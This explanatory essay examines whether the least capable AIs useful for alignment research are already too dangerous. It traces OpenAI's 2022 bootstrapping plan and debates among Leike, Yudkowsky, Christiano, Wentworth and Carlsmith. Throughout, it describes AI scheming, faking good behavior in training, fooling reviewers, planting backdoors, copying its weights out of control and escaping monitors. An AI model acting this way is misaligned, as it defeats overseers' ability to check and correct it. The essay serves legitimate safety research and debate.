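# Are the least capable AIs useful for alignment research already too dangerous?

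## What did OpenAI concede in 2022?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. Much of the field's worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because a misaligned AGI might cause an irreversible catastrophe. One strategy for avoiding this, called bootstrapping, is to use each generation of AI to help align the more capable next one. But the first AI capable enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use safely without the results of that research.

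In August 2022 the AI company OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, which adopted bootstrapping as the company's strategy and acknowledged this difficulty at the end of a list of limitations. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI the year before, wrote the plan with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu.

### The three pillars of the plan

The plan began with a method OpenAI already used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model such as GPT-3 learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, but that alone does not make it follow instructions. In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, and the developers train it to give answers that people would judge better. OpenAI had used RLHF to make the InstructGPT models, which people preferred to a pretrained model a hundred times larger. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing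 that went into GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. OpenAI still described these models as quite far from fully aligned, because they sometimes failed at simple instructions or gave false answers, and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

RLHF works only as far as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Few people could find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and OpenAI warned that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Its second pillar was therefore to train AIs that help people judge. It favored recursive reward modeling, in which AI helpers assist people in judging the work of other AIs, and developers repeat this for harder tasks. In early work, OpenAI had built a model that wrote chapter summaries, so that a person who had not read a book could judge a summary of the whole. Another model wrote criticisms of its own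 answers, and people who saw those criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

The third pillar was AI that does alignment research. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very hard. It settled for the more practical goal of building an AI that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Researchers would move from producing work to reviewing it, and would eventually hand over almost all of the thinking to AI. This plan assumed that reviewing research is easier than producing it, which critics dispute.

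OpenAI expected such an AI to be easier to align than a general-purpose one, since it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. Language models seemed well suited to alignment research because they had learned a lot about human values from the internet and, without further training, did not pursue goals of their own. Much of the research also involves text and code, which a model can work on without unrestricted internet access. In 2022, none of OpenAI's models was capable enough to do it.

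### Leike's minimal viable product

Leike had argued for this third pillar in March 2022, five months before the plan came out. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" (MVP) from the software business, where it means the simplest version of a product that people can use. An alignment MVP is an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align stronger AIs. Leike started from the premise that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems. That fraction may or may not include a complete solution to alignment. With an MVP, researchers would not have to find the complete solution by themselves.

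The MVP would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike asked what the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. He also thought a talent shortage was holding the field back, since his team had more promising projects than people to pursue them. With an MVP, an organization could get more research done by buying more computing power.

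In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike wrote that he thought an AI that helps with alignment research would be noticeably easier to align than a general-purpose agent that acts in the world like a CEO. The helper could know little about biology, physics or human society, and developers might even remove such knowledge on purpose. It could do without an internet connection, a lasting memory and long-range goals. Because it would not compete with other products in a market, its makers could accept methods that made it safer but slower or less capable. It could even fail to mention flaws it had noticed in a proposal, as long as people could find them another way. But Leike thought aligning the helper would be harder in one respect, because its research would shape the next generation of AI and so give a misaligned helper a path to power. People would therefore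 have to examine its work with unusual care.

The hope persisted after the original plan ended. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) restates it in much the same terms, arguing that AI research is a narrower task than AGI and has a smaller attack surface, but predicts that the plan will not work out as stated.

### The last limitation

OpenAI ended the plan with five limitations, the last of which goes against most of the reasoning above. OpenAI first admitted that models able to "meaningfully accelerate alignment research" might be no easier to align than AGI. It then used the phrase "in other words" to introduce a different point, that the least capable models that can help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". OpenAI concluded that if this is true, it would not get much help from its own systems.

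"In other words" is a mistake here because the passage makes two separate claims: that a useful research AI is as hard to align as AGI (the difficulty claim), and that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned (the danger claim). The danger claim can be true even if the difficulty claim is false. An elevator with bad brakes kills people, but elevator brakes are still far easier to build than a landing system for Mars. Likewise, a research AI might be deadly when misaligned and still be easier to align than AGI, for the reasons Leike gave.

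*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023), an essay on OpenAI's plan, argues that a highly capable automated researcher would itself be a significant threat to humanity's survival. The essay adds that such a researcher would probably still be easier to align than an AGI with the goal of maximizing human happiness, because its goal is narrower and people can judge its output more easily.

The implication also fails in the other direction, because every attempt to make a weak model fully honest might fail even though the model is unable to hurt anyone. That leaves four possible situations, which call for quite different responses.

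| | The helper is easier to align than AGI | The helper is as hard to align as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **A misaligned helper is survivable** | Researchers can start with imperfect helpers and improve them through use | Researchers can use helpers that they cannot align, and discard any work that they cannot check |
| **A misaligned helper could be catastrophic** | Researchers must align the helper without its help, but this is a smaller job than aligning AGI | Researchers must do a job as hard as aligning AGI before any help arrives |

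Bootstrapping fails outright only in the bottom right cell, where the plan replaces a hard problem with an equally hard one. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* adds that this might even make matters worse, since developers would then have two AIs to align.

The bottom left cell is worse than it looks, though. OpenAI called its approach iterative and empirical, meaning that researchers try to align capable systems, see what fails, and correct it. If one failure of the helper could be a catastrophe, they cannot learn to align it by trial and error. They would need to get its alignment right before relying on it, which might still be too hard even if the helper is easier to align than AGI.

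### Two thresholds

To examine the danger claim, suppose that capability is a single number. The usefulness threshold, *u*, is the lowest capability at which an AI speeds up alignment research enough to matter for the plan. The danger threshold, *d*, is the lowest capability at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe despite the precautions in place.

If *u* < *d*, AIs with capability *c* in the range *u* ≤ *c* < *d* are good enough to help, and people would survive them even if the alignment had failed, though such AIs might not do honest work. If *u* ≥ *d*, the range is empty, and people must align the helper before it can help. The danger claim is that *u* ≥ *d*. The thresholds do not settle the difficulty claim, which is about how hard the aligning would be.

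In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the range between the thresholds a "sweet spot", where AI can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. He thinks it is unclear whether anyone will get to benefit from such a zone, especially for long.

Capability varies by skill, so a single number doesn't really capture it. Leike discussed the plan in Daniel Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* and pointed out that language models were already vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts, but worse at arithmetic. Wide factual knowledge did not frighten him, but he was concerned about a model's ability to tell coherent lies, break through security to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another machine, or persuade an engineer to copy them.

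"The least capable model that can help" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which skills are being measured. Because a model has many skills, the issue is whether training can produce a mix that is useful but not dangerous, and whether it does so before producing a dangerous one. Leike called the order in which skills arrive an empirical question.

The usefulness threshold also depends on how much help the plan needs, and OpenAI's wording was loose about this. "Meaningfully accelerate" sets a higher bar than "can help with", which a good search engine would meet. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much the choice matters. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes faster by a factor of at most

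1 / (1 − *p*).

Automating half the work makes it twice as fast, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, and spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. Doing even one thousand years of work in a week would be a speedup of 52,000 times, and *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calculates that AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work to reach it. The essay also describes a more modest case, in which AI writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours and a researcher checks each one in an hour, a speedup of 100 times. It expects AIs well short of AGI to double productivity at most.

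An AI that doubles the speed of research and one that increases it a hundredfold could easily fall on opposite sides of *d*, so people who use the term "MVP" may be talking about different machines. Leike's MVP of March 2022 only had to accelerate research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith applied the term to AI that does alignment research at or above the level of the top human experts, which is a much higher *u*.

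Precautions can raise the level of capability at which an AI becomes dangerous. An AI that could do great harm with an internet connection and thousands of users might do very little on an isolated computer with one researcher reading its output. Leike's safeguards were no internet access, no contact with large numbers of people, and no running of arbitrary code. He expected them to widen the safety margin for a while, but not to contain a very smart system that was trying to break out.

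A precaution that raises *d* can also raise *u*. In December 2022 Leike wrote that the helper doesn't need to run arbitrary code. But in July 2023 he listed implementing and running machine learning experiments among the tasks he hoped to automate. An AI that is only allowed to propose experiments has to be a better researcher to save people as much time as one that is allowed to run them.

### The conditions for success and the missing test

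Even a wide gap between *u* and *d* would not be enough for the plan. A commenter on Leike's March 2022 proposal worked out what it required, and arrived at three conditions:

1. Developers can build models that are capable of alignment research and not dangerous themselves, and recursive reward modeling can align these models well enough to get useful research out of them.
2. They can do so before anyone builds a model whose safety depends on more alignment progress than the helpers needed.
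3. The helpers are available for long enough before the danger arrives, or speed up the work by enough, that alignment progress in that period at least roughly matches all the progress before it.

The thresholds cover only part of the first condition. The other two conditions are about time and other developers. A careful company could find a safe and useful helper and still fail, because a less careful competitor passed *d* in the meantime or because the helper had only a few months to work. The commenter expected people to disagree mainly about two things. One was whether a model can do somewhat better alignment research than people without containing an "inner agent", meaning a part that pursues its own aims. The other was whether people would get significant work out of an MVP before someone built a system that couldn't be made safe without new ideas.

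OpenAI admitted in 2022 that the least capable models useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous. In December of that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, praised the company for publishing a plan, although they disagreed with it. Their colleague Rob Bensinger passed on their request that readers write out their own criticisms before seeing MIRI's, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. One commenter, who spent about two hours on a reply, wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could turn out false, and set up a procedure that would force it to change course if they did. The commenter noted that OpenAI had neither made precise its assumption that the least capable useful models would be safe enough, nor offered any way to monitor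 whether it held. The commenter also asked whether the company would simply keep building more capable models in the hope that the next one would be good enough to help.

This is a strong objection. When a model turns out to be no help with alignment research, its developers learn only that *u* is higher. The natural response is to build a more capable model and try again. If the danger threshold *d* is lower than *u*, developers who keep doing this will pass *d* before they reach *u*, and they can't tell from the lack of useful results that they have passed it.

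Leike's December post gives part of an answer. He expected a much weaker system than the critics had in mind to help with his team's kind of research, and if he was right, he could demonstrate it with "relatively mundane AI systems" that posed no catastrophic risk. Such a demonstration would be strong evidence against the claim that the least capable useful systems are already too dangerous, at least for the amount of help it delivered. But the plan cannot fail this test, because it sets no point at which the developers should give up if the mundane systems do not help.

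Seven months later, he described a better proposal to Filan. OpenAI could measure how good each model is at deception and at copying itself out of the company's control, and compare this with how much the model helps alignment researchers. The comparison would give a developer some idea of which threshold its models were approaching faster. To act on the results, the developer would also have to decide in advance which score on the dangerous skills would make it stop.

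## Does useful alignment research require a dangerous AI?

Leike wanted to measure whether AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky expects the usefulness and the danger to arrive together. He argues, roughly, that alignment needs new science, and that new science requires consequentialist reasoning, which means planning that searches for whatever actions bring about a chosen outcome, including ways around obstacles. If training has given such a planner the wrong goal, it would also look for ways around the people supervising it.

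### From new science to dangerous planning

The fullest version of this argument is *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024), which is not an official MIRI statement but largely agrees with MIRI's views. To meet its high bar for usefulness, an AI must speed up, by a factor of 30, the work of building a more powerful AI that people can confidently expect to follow directions and not to disempower humanity. According to the paper, this work would require new mathematics in which each theory builds on the last, large experiments, and engineering more complicated than anything behind current models. The paper doesn't defend this expectation at length, so anyone who thinks alignment is mostly ordinary machine learning can reject the argument at its first step.

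Nobody knows how to cure cancer, so people can't write out instructions for an AI to follow. They can only describe the result they want. An AI that pursues this result will run into problems that nobody foresaw, and there are far too many possible problems for training to supply an answer to each. Storing a description of the result and planning a route to it as problems come up takes less computing and works in more situations.

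What researchers need to know also changes as they work. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. An AI doing comparable work would have to choose for itself what to learn next. A person could make those choices instead, but would first have to understand the problem, so the work would go little faster than human research. *Without fundamental advances* allows that the AI's planning could be imperfect and constrained by rules, as long as it works often enough to get hard research done.

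The last step concerns an AI's goals, which developers shape by rewarding its behavior, though different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose developers reward an AI for solving puzzles and penalize it for hacking the program that checks its solutions. It might learn not to cheat, or it might learn the false belief that cheating doesn't work, and later discover that it does. An AI trained to make money legally might learn to pursue money, plus a separate habit of rejecting actions that look like theft. It could then get someone else to steal. The better an AI is at getting around obstacles, the less protection such a habit gives.

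According to the same account, escaping from a careful laboratory would still be "incredibly difficult", but perhaps not much more difficult than the research the AI is there to do. Close monitoring helps because it hinders escape much more than it hinders honest work. But monitoring and other precautions also slow the research. According to the text, plans like OpenAI's will therefore be either extremely dangerous or not helpful enough, depending on how cautious the developer is.

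The step about planning seems to me the best supported of the three, but it only concerns what an AI can do. It does not show that a good planner will have goals of its own beyond its task.

### Yudkowsky's exchange with Ngo

Yudkowsky defended the view in a long online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. He asked readers not to treat any one point as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person disagrees.

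Yudkowsky expected that once AGI existed, people would have between three months and two years before too many developers had it. He thought that for humanity to survive, someone would have to use an early AGI to do something drastic that stopped the other developers. His usual example was building tiny machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, though he said this was not his real proposal. Ngo asked whether the AGI could instead make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that designing the tiny machines would be safer. To solve alignment, an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he thought an AI that understood those subjects could easily find dangerous strategies.

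This argument is different from the one about planning, and it bears on Leike's hope for a narrow helper. Leike later suggested that the helper could know little about human society, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of that knowledge alignment research needs. But any helper would need to know a lot about AI to do Leike's kind of research.

Ngo distinguished between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. GPT-3 could already do a range of reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. People want power partly because they evolved in tribes where having it was an advantage, whereas an AI trained on science would have no such history. Ngo thought such an AI could noticeably exceed human level and still answer questions fairly safely.

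Yudkowsky replied that skills have more in common than they appear to. For example, nobody can train an AI to be very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones. He thought that people prove theorems with much the same abilities that they use to make tools and manipulate each other, so an AI that was good enough at one might be good at the others. He conceded that a shallow system with a huge memory and a lot of search might prove a single theorem slightly beyond human reach, but he saw no significant overlap between that and solving alignment. He also conceded that an AI trained only on subjects like math, and no smarter overall than a "village idiot", would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

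When Ngo asked what doing science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. His case against Ngo depends on the answer, so this is a serious gap. The 2024 argument about obstacles partly fills it.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, explains in its tenth point why a dangerous helper would be hard to align. Developers cannot learn from a lethal mistake, so they have to train the AI while it is too weak to make one, and its good behavior then has to carry over when it becomes capable enough to do so. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve this problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he does not expect them to get that chance.

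### Leike's and Christiano's replies

In December 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, though they disagreed with the approach, which they described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Bensinger explained that they valued the plan because writing one forces a developer to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice mistakes. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, since Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan. Leike welcomed the criticism and linked to his defense of the approach, adding that he did not expect it to persuade most people there.

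One section of that defense answers the objection that only AIs too dangerous to run can do alignment research. Leike agreed that it is hopeless to model the thoughts of an AI much smarter than oneself, but he thought people who understood the rewards it was trained on could say something about what it would try to do. This is a weak reply because, as Leike acknowledged, training can produce goals that differ from the rewards. Responding to this defense in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked how it would help him to know that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen was going to try to checkmate him.

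Leike's better reply was that a much weaker AI could help. His example was a theorem prover, an AI that takes a mathematical statement and produces a proof or a counterexample. A simple program can check each proof, so people do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. Leike expected a prover to speed up any alignment research based on formal math and help find security holes in software. Mowshowitz agreed that such a system could be both safe and useful. But by then OpenAI had said it wanted to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher, and he did not see how a theorem prover amounted to one.

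Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, had already questioned Yudkowsky's view in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 discussion of Leike's MVP proposal. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky had consistently expressed confidence that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would also be trying to kill people, but had never really explained why. Christiano suspected that the view came partly from a belief that AI would start improving itself explosively before it became good at other research. He thought this was probably wrong. He expected self-improvement to become critical at about the time AIs surpassed people at AI research, and gave roughly even odds that this would happen before AIs made progress on alignment.

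He also thought that related predictions had held up poorly. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued against Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool that only gives people information, partly because he thought it would be very hard to get an AI to tell which information a person would consider relevant. Language models turned out to be able to do this while still far from being able to kill everyone.

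That failure is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's intuitions less, but it is only indirect evidence about research, because working out what a person wants to know takes much less planning than a year-long scientific project. Christiano still thought there was a significant chance that everyone would die because nobody had found a way to make an AI reveal what it was really thinking.

### Assisting research and doing it

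A commenter on Leike's defense proposed that doing good alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning but assisting it does not. Google Docs, for example, assists alignment researchers, and nobody worries that it will take over the world. The commenter was happy for OpenAI to build tools that made researchers 20% more productive, but would not call that a plan for solving alignment. Such tools would also not deliver what Leike had promised, because the field would be just as short of talented people and organizations still could not turn computing power into research. The commenter's test for an AI that does the research itself was that doubling its chips should almost double its progress.

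The gap between the two is very large. By Amdahl's law, automating 20% of the work raises output only 1.25 times, and people still do 800 of every 1,000 hours of it. The 30-fold speedup in *Without fundamental advances* requires AI to do about 96.7% of the work. Leike's target of 99% to 99.9% would leave people one to ten hours in every 1,000.

At that point, people can no longer do much of the planning themselves. Leike told Filan that he expected the wider AI field to automate the design and running of experiments. His own team's job would be to automate the remaining decisions, from choosing research directions to deciding what to do after finishing a paper. The critics think those decisions require consequentialist reasoning. A theorem prover makes none of them, so its safety is little evidence that the automated researcher Leike wanted to build would be safe.

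Leike answered the commenter by asking how much consequentialist reasoning it takes to do 95% or 99% of alignment work, and what the term covers. He imagined a theorem prover trained like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would learn from the results of a search for successful proofs, so one could call it a consequentialist, but its objective would not extend beyond proving the current theorem. Leike thought the boundaries developers set for an episode, the stretch of work over which training adds up rewards, would matter a lot, at least in the medium term. If an episode covers only one theorem, training does not reward the AI for any later effects of its actions.

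Short episodes make a planner safer, but they may not be enough for research. If one episode covers a year-long project, training rewards plans that span the year. If developers divide the project into short tasks, someone has to choose the tasks, and Mowshowitz asked whether that would be a person. If a person chooses them, the speedup is limited by how fast that person can choose.

Christiano preferred another way of limiting the planning, called process-based supervision. People, with help from AI, judge an AI's proposed actions before it carries them out, instead of rewarding whatever gets good results. Rewarding results is riskier, because an AI might get the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or computers that record the reward. But an AI that must justify every action in advance will do worse once it understands consequences that its supervisors don't. In 2023 Christiano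 thought this disadvantage was still small in most fields, though it could grow quickly. He found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before a takeover became a significant risk, but Mowshowitz found this very hard to imagine.

The commenter also worried that developers might not notice when an AI went from assisting with research to dangerous planning. An AI that began to plan better would appear to be getting better at its job, and developers who wanted more useful research would have good reason to keep training it to plan.

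### The argument in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares separate a weak version of AI-assisted alignment from a strong one. In the weak version, AI helps with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They think fairly unintelligent AIs might manage this, but say that seeing a problem inside a model is not the same as knowing how to fix it. In the strong version, AI solves the alignment problem itself. They argue that a human-level AI could not do this, and that one smarter than humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to build or trust before alignment is solved.

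A critic of this passage replied that AI does not have to surpass the geniuses, and that AIs people could trust with year-long tasks would be enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) describes how that might work. People would build a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers, which would take over the remaining alignment problems, and each AI would then only have to align a slightly more capable successor. People would still have to align the first AI without help, but it could be less capable than the later ones. Mowshowitz had already compared such chains to a game of telephone, in which mistakes accumulate from one generation to the next.

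In another 2025 post, on the forum LessWrong, the writer argued that an AI smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel successfully would be an unstable state of affairs at best, and might be impossible. He or she did not think AI could make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically dangerous. One reader disagreed, but did not claim that a safely weak AI could take over all safety research. He accepted that an AI capable of this might outperform the top human experts, and hoped that people could align it well enough, perhaps after gaining a few extra years. He thought that people could safely defer to such an AI if it was trustworthy and had good judgment, which is a much less demanding standard than having a complete and correct set of human values.

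On this view, the AI that finally takes over the research could be dangerous if misaligned, but there is still hope that weaker AIs can help people prepare for it and that it can be aligned well enough. Carlsmith defends the second hope in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a response to the book. He argues that an AI doing safety work does not need long-term goals about the world, and that its motives need not resemble human virtue as long as they lead it to behave safely whenever it has a real chance to go rogue. But he admits that an AI with even some long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan that its other motives did not rule out, and that an AI might fake good behavior during training.

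## Can people check alignment research done by an AI they do not trust?

Even an AI that fakes good behavior during training might produce useful research, as long as people can tell its good work from its bad. The more reliably people can check an AI's work, the less aligned it has to be. Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people would have to mistrust an AI helper in any case and discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate.

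### Why checking might be easier than doing

Leike expected this to work because he thinks evaluation (judging whether a piece of work is good) is usually easier than generation (producing it). Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build. But there are exceptions, such as signatures, where writing your own is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Shoppers would also need expensive lab equipment to tell whether a food supplement contains what is listed on its label, and Leike noted that low-quality products are often widespread in such markets.

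Leike's most relevant example was NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. In an experiment, separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. Leike called this incredibly high, given how little time the reviewers had spent.

Agreement of 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that the second committee would reject 46% of the papers the first had accepted. Committees can also agree and both be wrong. In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Jeffrey Ladish allowed that OpenAI might be right that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he pointed out that evaluating it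 is difficult at present.

Leike also argued that if checking alignment research were as hard as doing it, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who solved the problem could not convince the others. But the errors in human researchers' work are mostly honest mistakes, while an AI that developers reward for winning approval may learn to produce work that wins approval even when it is wrong.

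### Proposals that only look good

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had raised this problem earlier in 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. If developers select for proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Wentworth argued that when this is the main problem, evaluating proposals is no easier than generating them.

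Christiano replied that it depends on the field. He thought good work in math, physics and computer science is far easier to recognize than to produce, even without formal proofs. In other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgments, he thought the gap is small. He put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth thought work is easier to check in some fields because they have precise definitions of the things they study, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano answered that a good definition is also much easier to recognize than to invent.

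Another participant used the encryption standard AES to question that answer. Cryptographers had to discover many kinds of attack before they could recognize a good cipher, and designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort. They still can't prove that it is secure. This seems to me a good point about new fields, where learning to judge the work can take most of the effort. If alignment is like this, people would need to do much of the research themselves before they could safely review an AI's work.

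One commenter illustrated the danger with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible texts of a certain length look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of these are correct. Then only one persuasive proposal in 2^100, or about 10^30, is correct. An AI that picked a persuasive proposal at random would almost certainly pick an incorrect one. To be useful, it would need another 100 bits of selection for correctness, where each bit halves the number of candidates, and selecting harder for persuasiveness would not provide them.

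More time for review would help, but perhaps not enough. According to guesses in a follow-up comment, 2^300 proposals would pass the quick checks used in training, 2^250 would convince Christiano after a day, and 2^150 would still convince him after five years. Even then, there would be about 10^15 persuasive proposals for every correct one.

Christiano rejected this kind of argument because it applies equally to people. Almost every text that would persuade a reviewer is wrong, whoever writes it, yet human researchers sometimes write correct ones. Counting persuasive texts also gives the same answer however smart the reviewer is, which he took as a sign that it misses what matters. He instead imagined delegating the work to sociopathic humans. He thought they would obviously find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work if the review was short. In a long review, with equally well-informed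 critics pointing out holes, he thought good work would quickly become easier than fooling the reviewer, though this would depend on the kind of work.

Wentworth replied that people can inspect their own thinking, so they can trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the proposal itself. An AI might think so differently from people that faking a humanlike line of reasoning would be easier for it than following one.

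I think Christiano is right that the count proves little, because nobody picks proposals at random. The commenter who made the count also said that truth-seeking people explore only a tiny part of the persuasive proposals, and that most of the proposals in that part are correct. But the count shows that passing review is weak evidence that a proposal is correct unless something else pushes the AI toward the truth. Another commenter suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for approval, which would avoid most of the pressure to fool reviewers.

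Leike conceded part of Wentworth's objection. He thought it unlikely that unaided people would reject every bad proposal, although he wasn't certain they would fail with the first systems that could do useful alignment research. He relied on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants can judge alignment research better than they can produce it.

### How many bad proposals get through

Leike added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, since developers can use more computing power to replace the good ones. Suppose that an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and that reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. They accept 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted proposals are good. Having the AI write 10,000 proposals would not improve this percentage, because the reviewers would accept ten times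 as many of both. But if they accepted only 0.1% of the bad proposals among the original 1,000, they would accept about one, and about 90% of the accepted proposals would be good.

Adding a second reviewer with the same 5% error rate also helps if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Only 0.25% of the bad proposals would then pass both reviews, and about 77% of all the proposals that passed both would be good. The second review adds nothing if both reviewers miss the same flaws.

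All these figures are for an AI that makes only honest mistakes. A deceptive AI could learn which flaws its reviewers overlook and write proposals that contain them. If half of the bad proposals got through instead of 5%, fewer than 2% of the accepted ones would be good. Reviewers who had measured their error rate on honest work would not know that it had risen. The AI could also hold back its good ideas, leaving even perfect reviewers with nothing to accept.

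*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* admits that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw they can exploit later. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code and miss the problem. People normally test code by running it, but that isn't safe if the code might help the AI escape. Leike thought rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, in which case generation would be easier than evaluation.

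His remedy was to reject anything the AI could not support with evidence, even if this wasted some good work.

### Philosophy and other work without tests

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, asked Leike what would happen when alignment research ran into philosophical problems. In the forum discussion *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* (2022), Dai pointed out that people easily accept bad philosophical ideas, although they seem to make progress in the long run in a way nobody understands. AI might fail to help with philosophy, or it might lead people to wrong conclusions they would otherwise have avoided.

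Leike agreed that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate, and he wasn't sure it is always easier to evaluate than to produce. He could more easily imagine an AI writing a manifesto that was persuasive and hard to refute than making a false technical claim that was persuasive and hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the worst outcomes required solving many new philosophical problems. He thought people could postpone some, such as whether AIs deserve moral consideration.

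Dai replied that a short list could still be a big problem, and that AIs would soon be making persuasive arguments for their own rights. Dai was especially worried that the plan would appear to work while people were accepting persuasive but wrong arguments. Leike's plan has no obvious defense against this, because the people who would have to notice the failure are the same people the arguments have misled. Dai suggested training AI on all the necessary kinds of reasoning in parallel, so that developers would find out early if philosophy was lagging behind.

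Carlsmith generalized the problem in 2025, dividing research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number improved. In normal science, they rely on experiments and math. In what he called conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue, and, as in philosophy, they may disagree for a very long time. He was fairly optimistic about checking alignment research because much of it is experimental. He was most worried about the conceptual part, such as identifying new threats or arguing that a system is safe before anyone can test it.

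He proposed automating the experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual research. He was cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the top human alignment researchers would not require major conceptual advances that people couldn't test. One reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work, because experimenters are often not measuring what they think they are. This weakens the case for automating experiments first, but later experiments can expose some of those mistakes.

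### What evidence could support trust

Carlsmith expected that any AI that could escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the top human experts. If so, the usefulness threshold is no higher than the danger threshold, even by his demanding standard of usefulness. He therefore worried mostly that people might have a capable AI and fail to get good research out of it safely.

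Poor evaluation could cause this even if the AI had no hidden plans. It might flatter its reviewers' biases or cheat on tests, or the reviewers might not know what to make of its work. The field might also lack the time, money or examples of good research needed to train the AI well. Carlsmith took some comfort in companies' need to solve similar evaluation problems to automate other work, such as finding cures for cancer. But a company can redo an ordinary training run spoiled by flattery or cheating, while people may not get another chance if flattery or cheating leads them to believe that a dangerous AI is safe.

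Carlsmith also distinguished between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much less convincing. Similarly, evidence that an AI is honestly trying to help makes its research easier to trust.

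One way to get such evidence is to study how the AI's behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2 for evidence of how it might do on level 3. Researchers can also test their methods of review. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI whose training data didn't include those results. Researchers could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

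The behavioral evidence is much weaker if the AI is scheming, Carlsmith's term for working against people to gain power. A scheming AI could behave well at levels 1 and 2 because it knew people were checking. Interpretability tools might reveal this, but Carlsmith noted that an AI able to control its own internal states could mislead them too. He hoped that the first AIs capable of the research would not scheme, or that developers could detect and prevent scheming. He thought people might temporarily use a scheming AI, under strong safeguards, for research they could check very thoroughly, but he called this idea scary.

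### Assisted review in 2026

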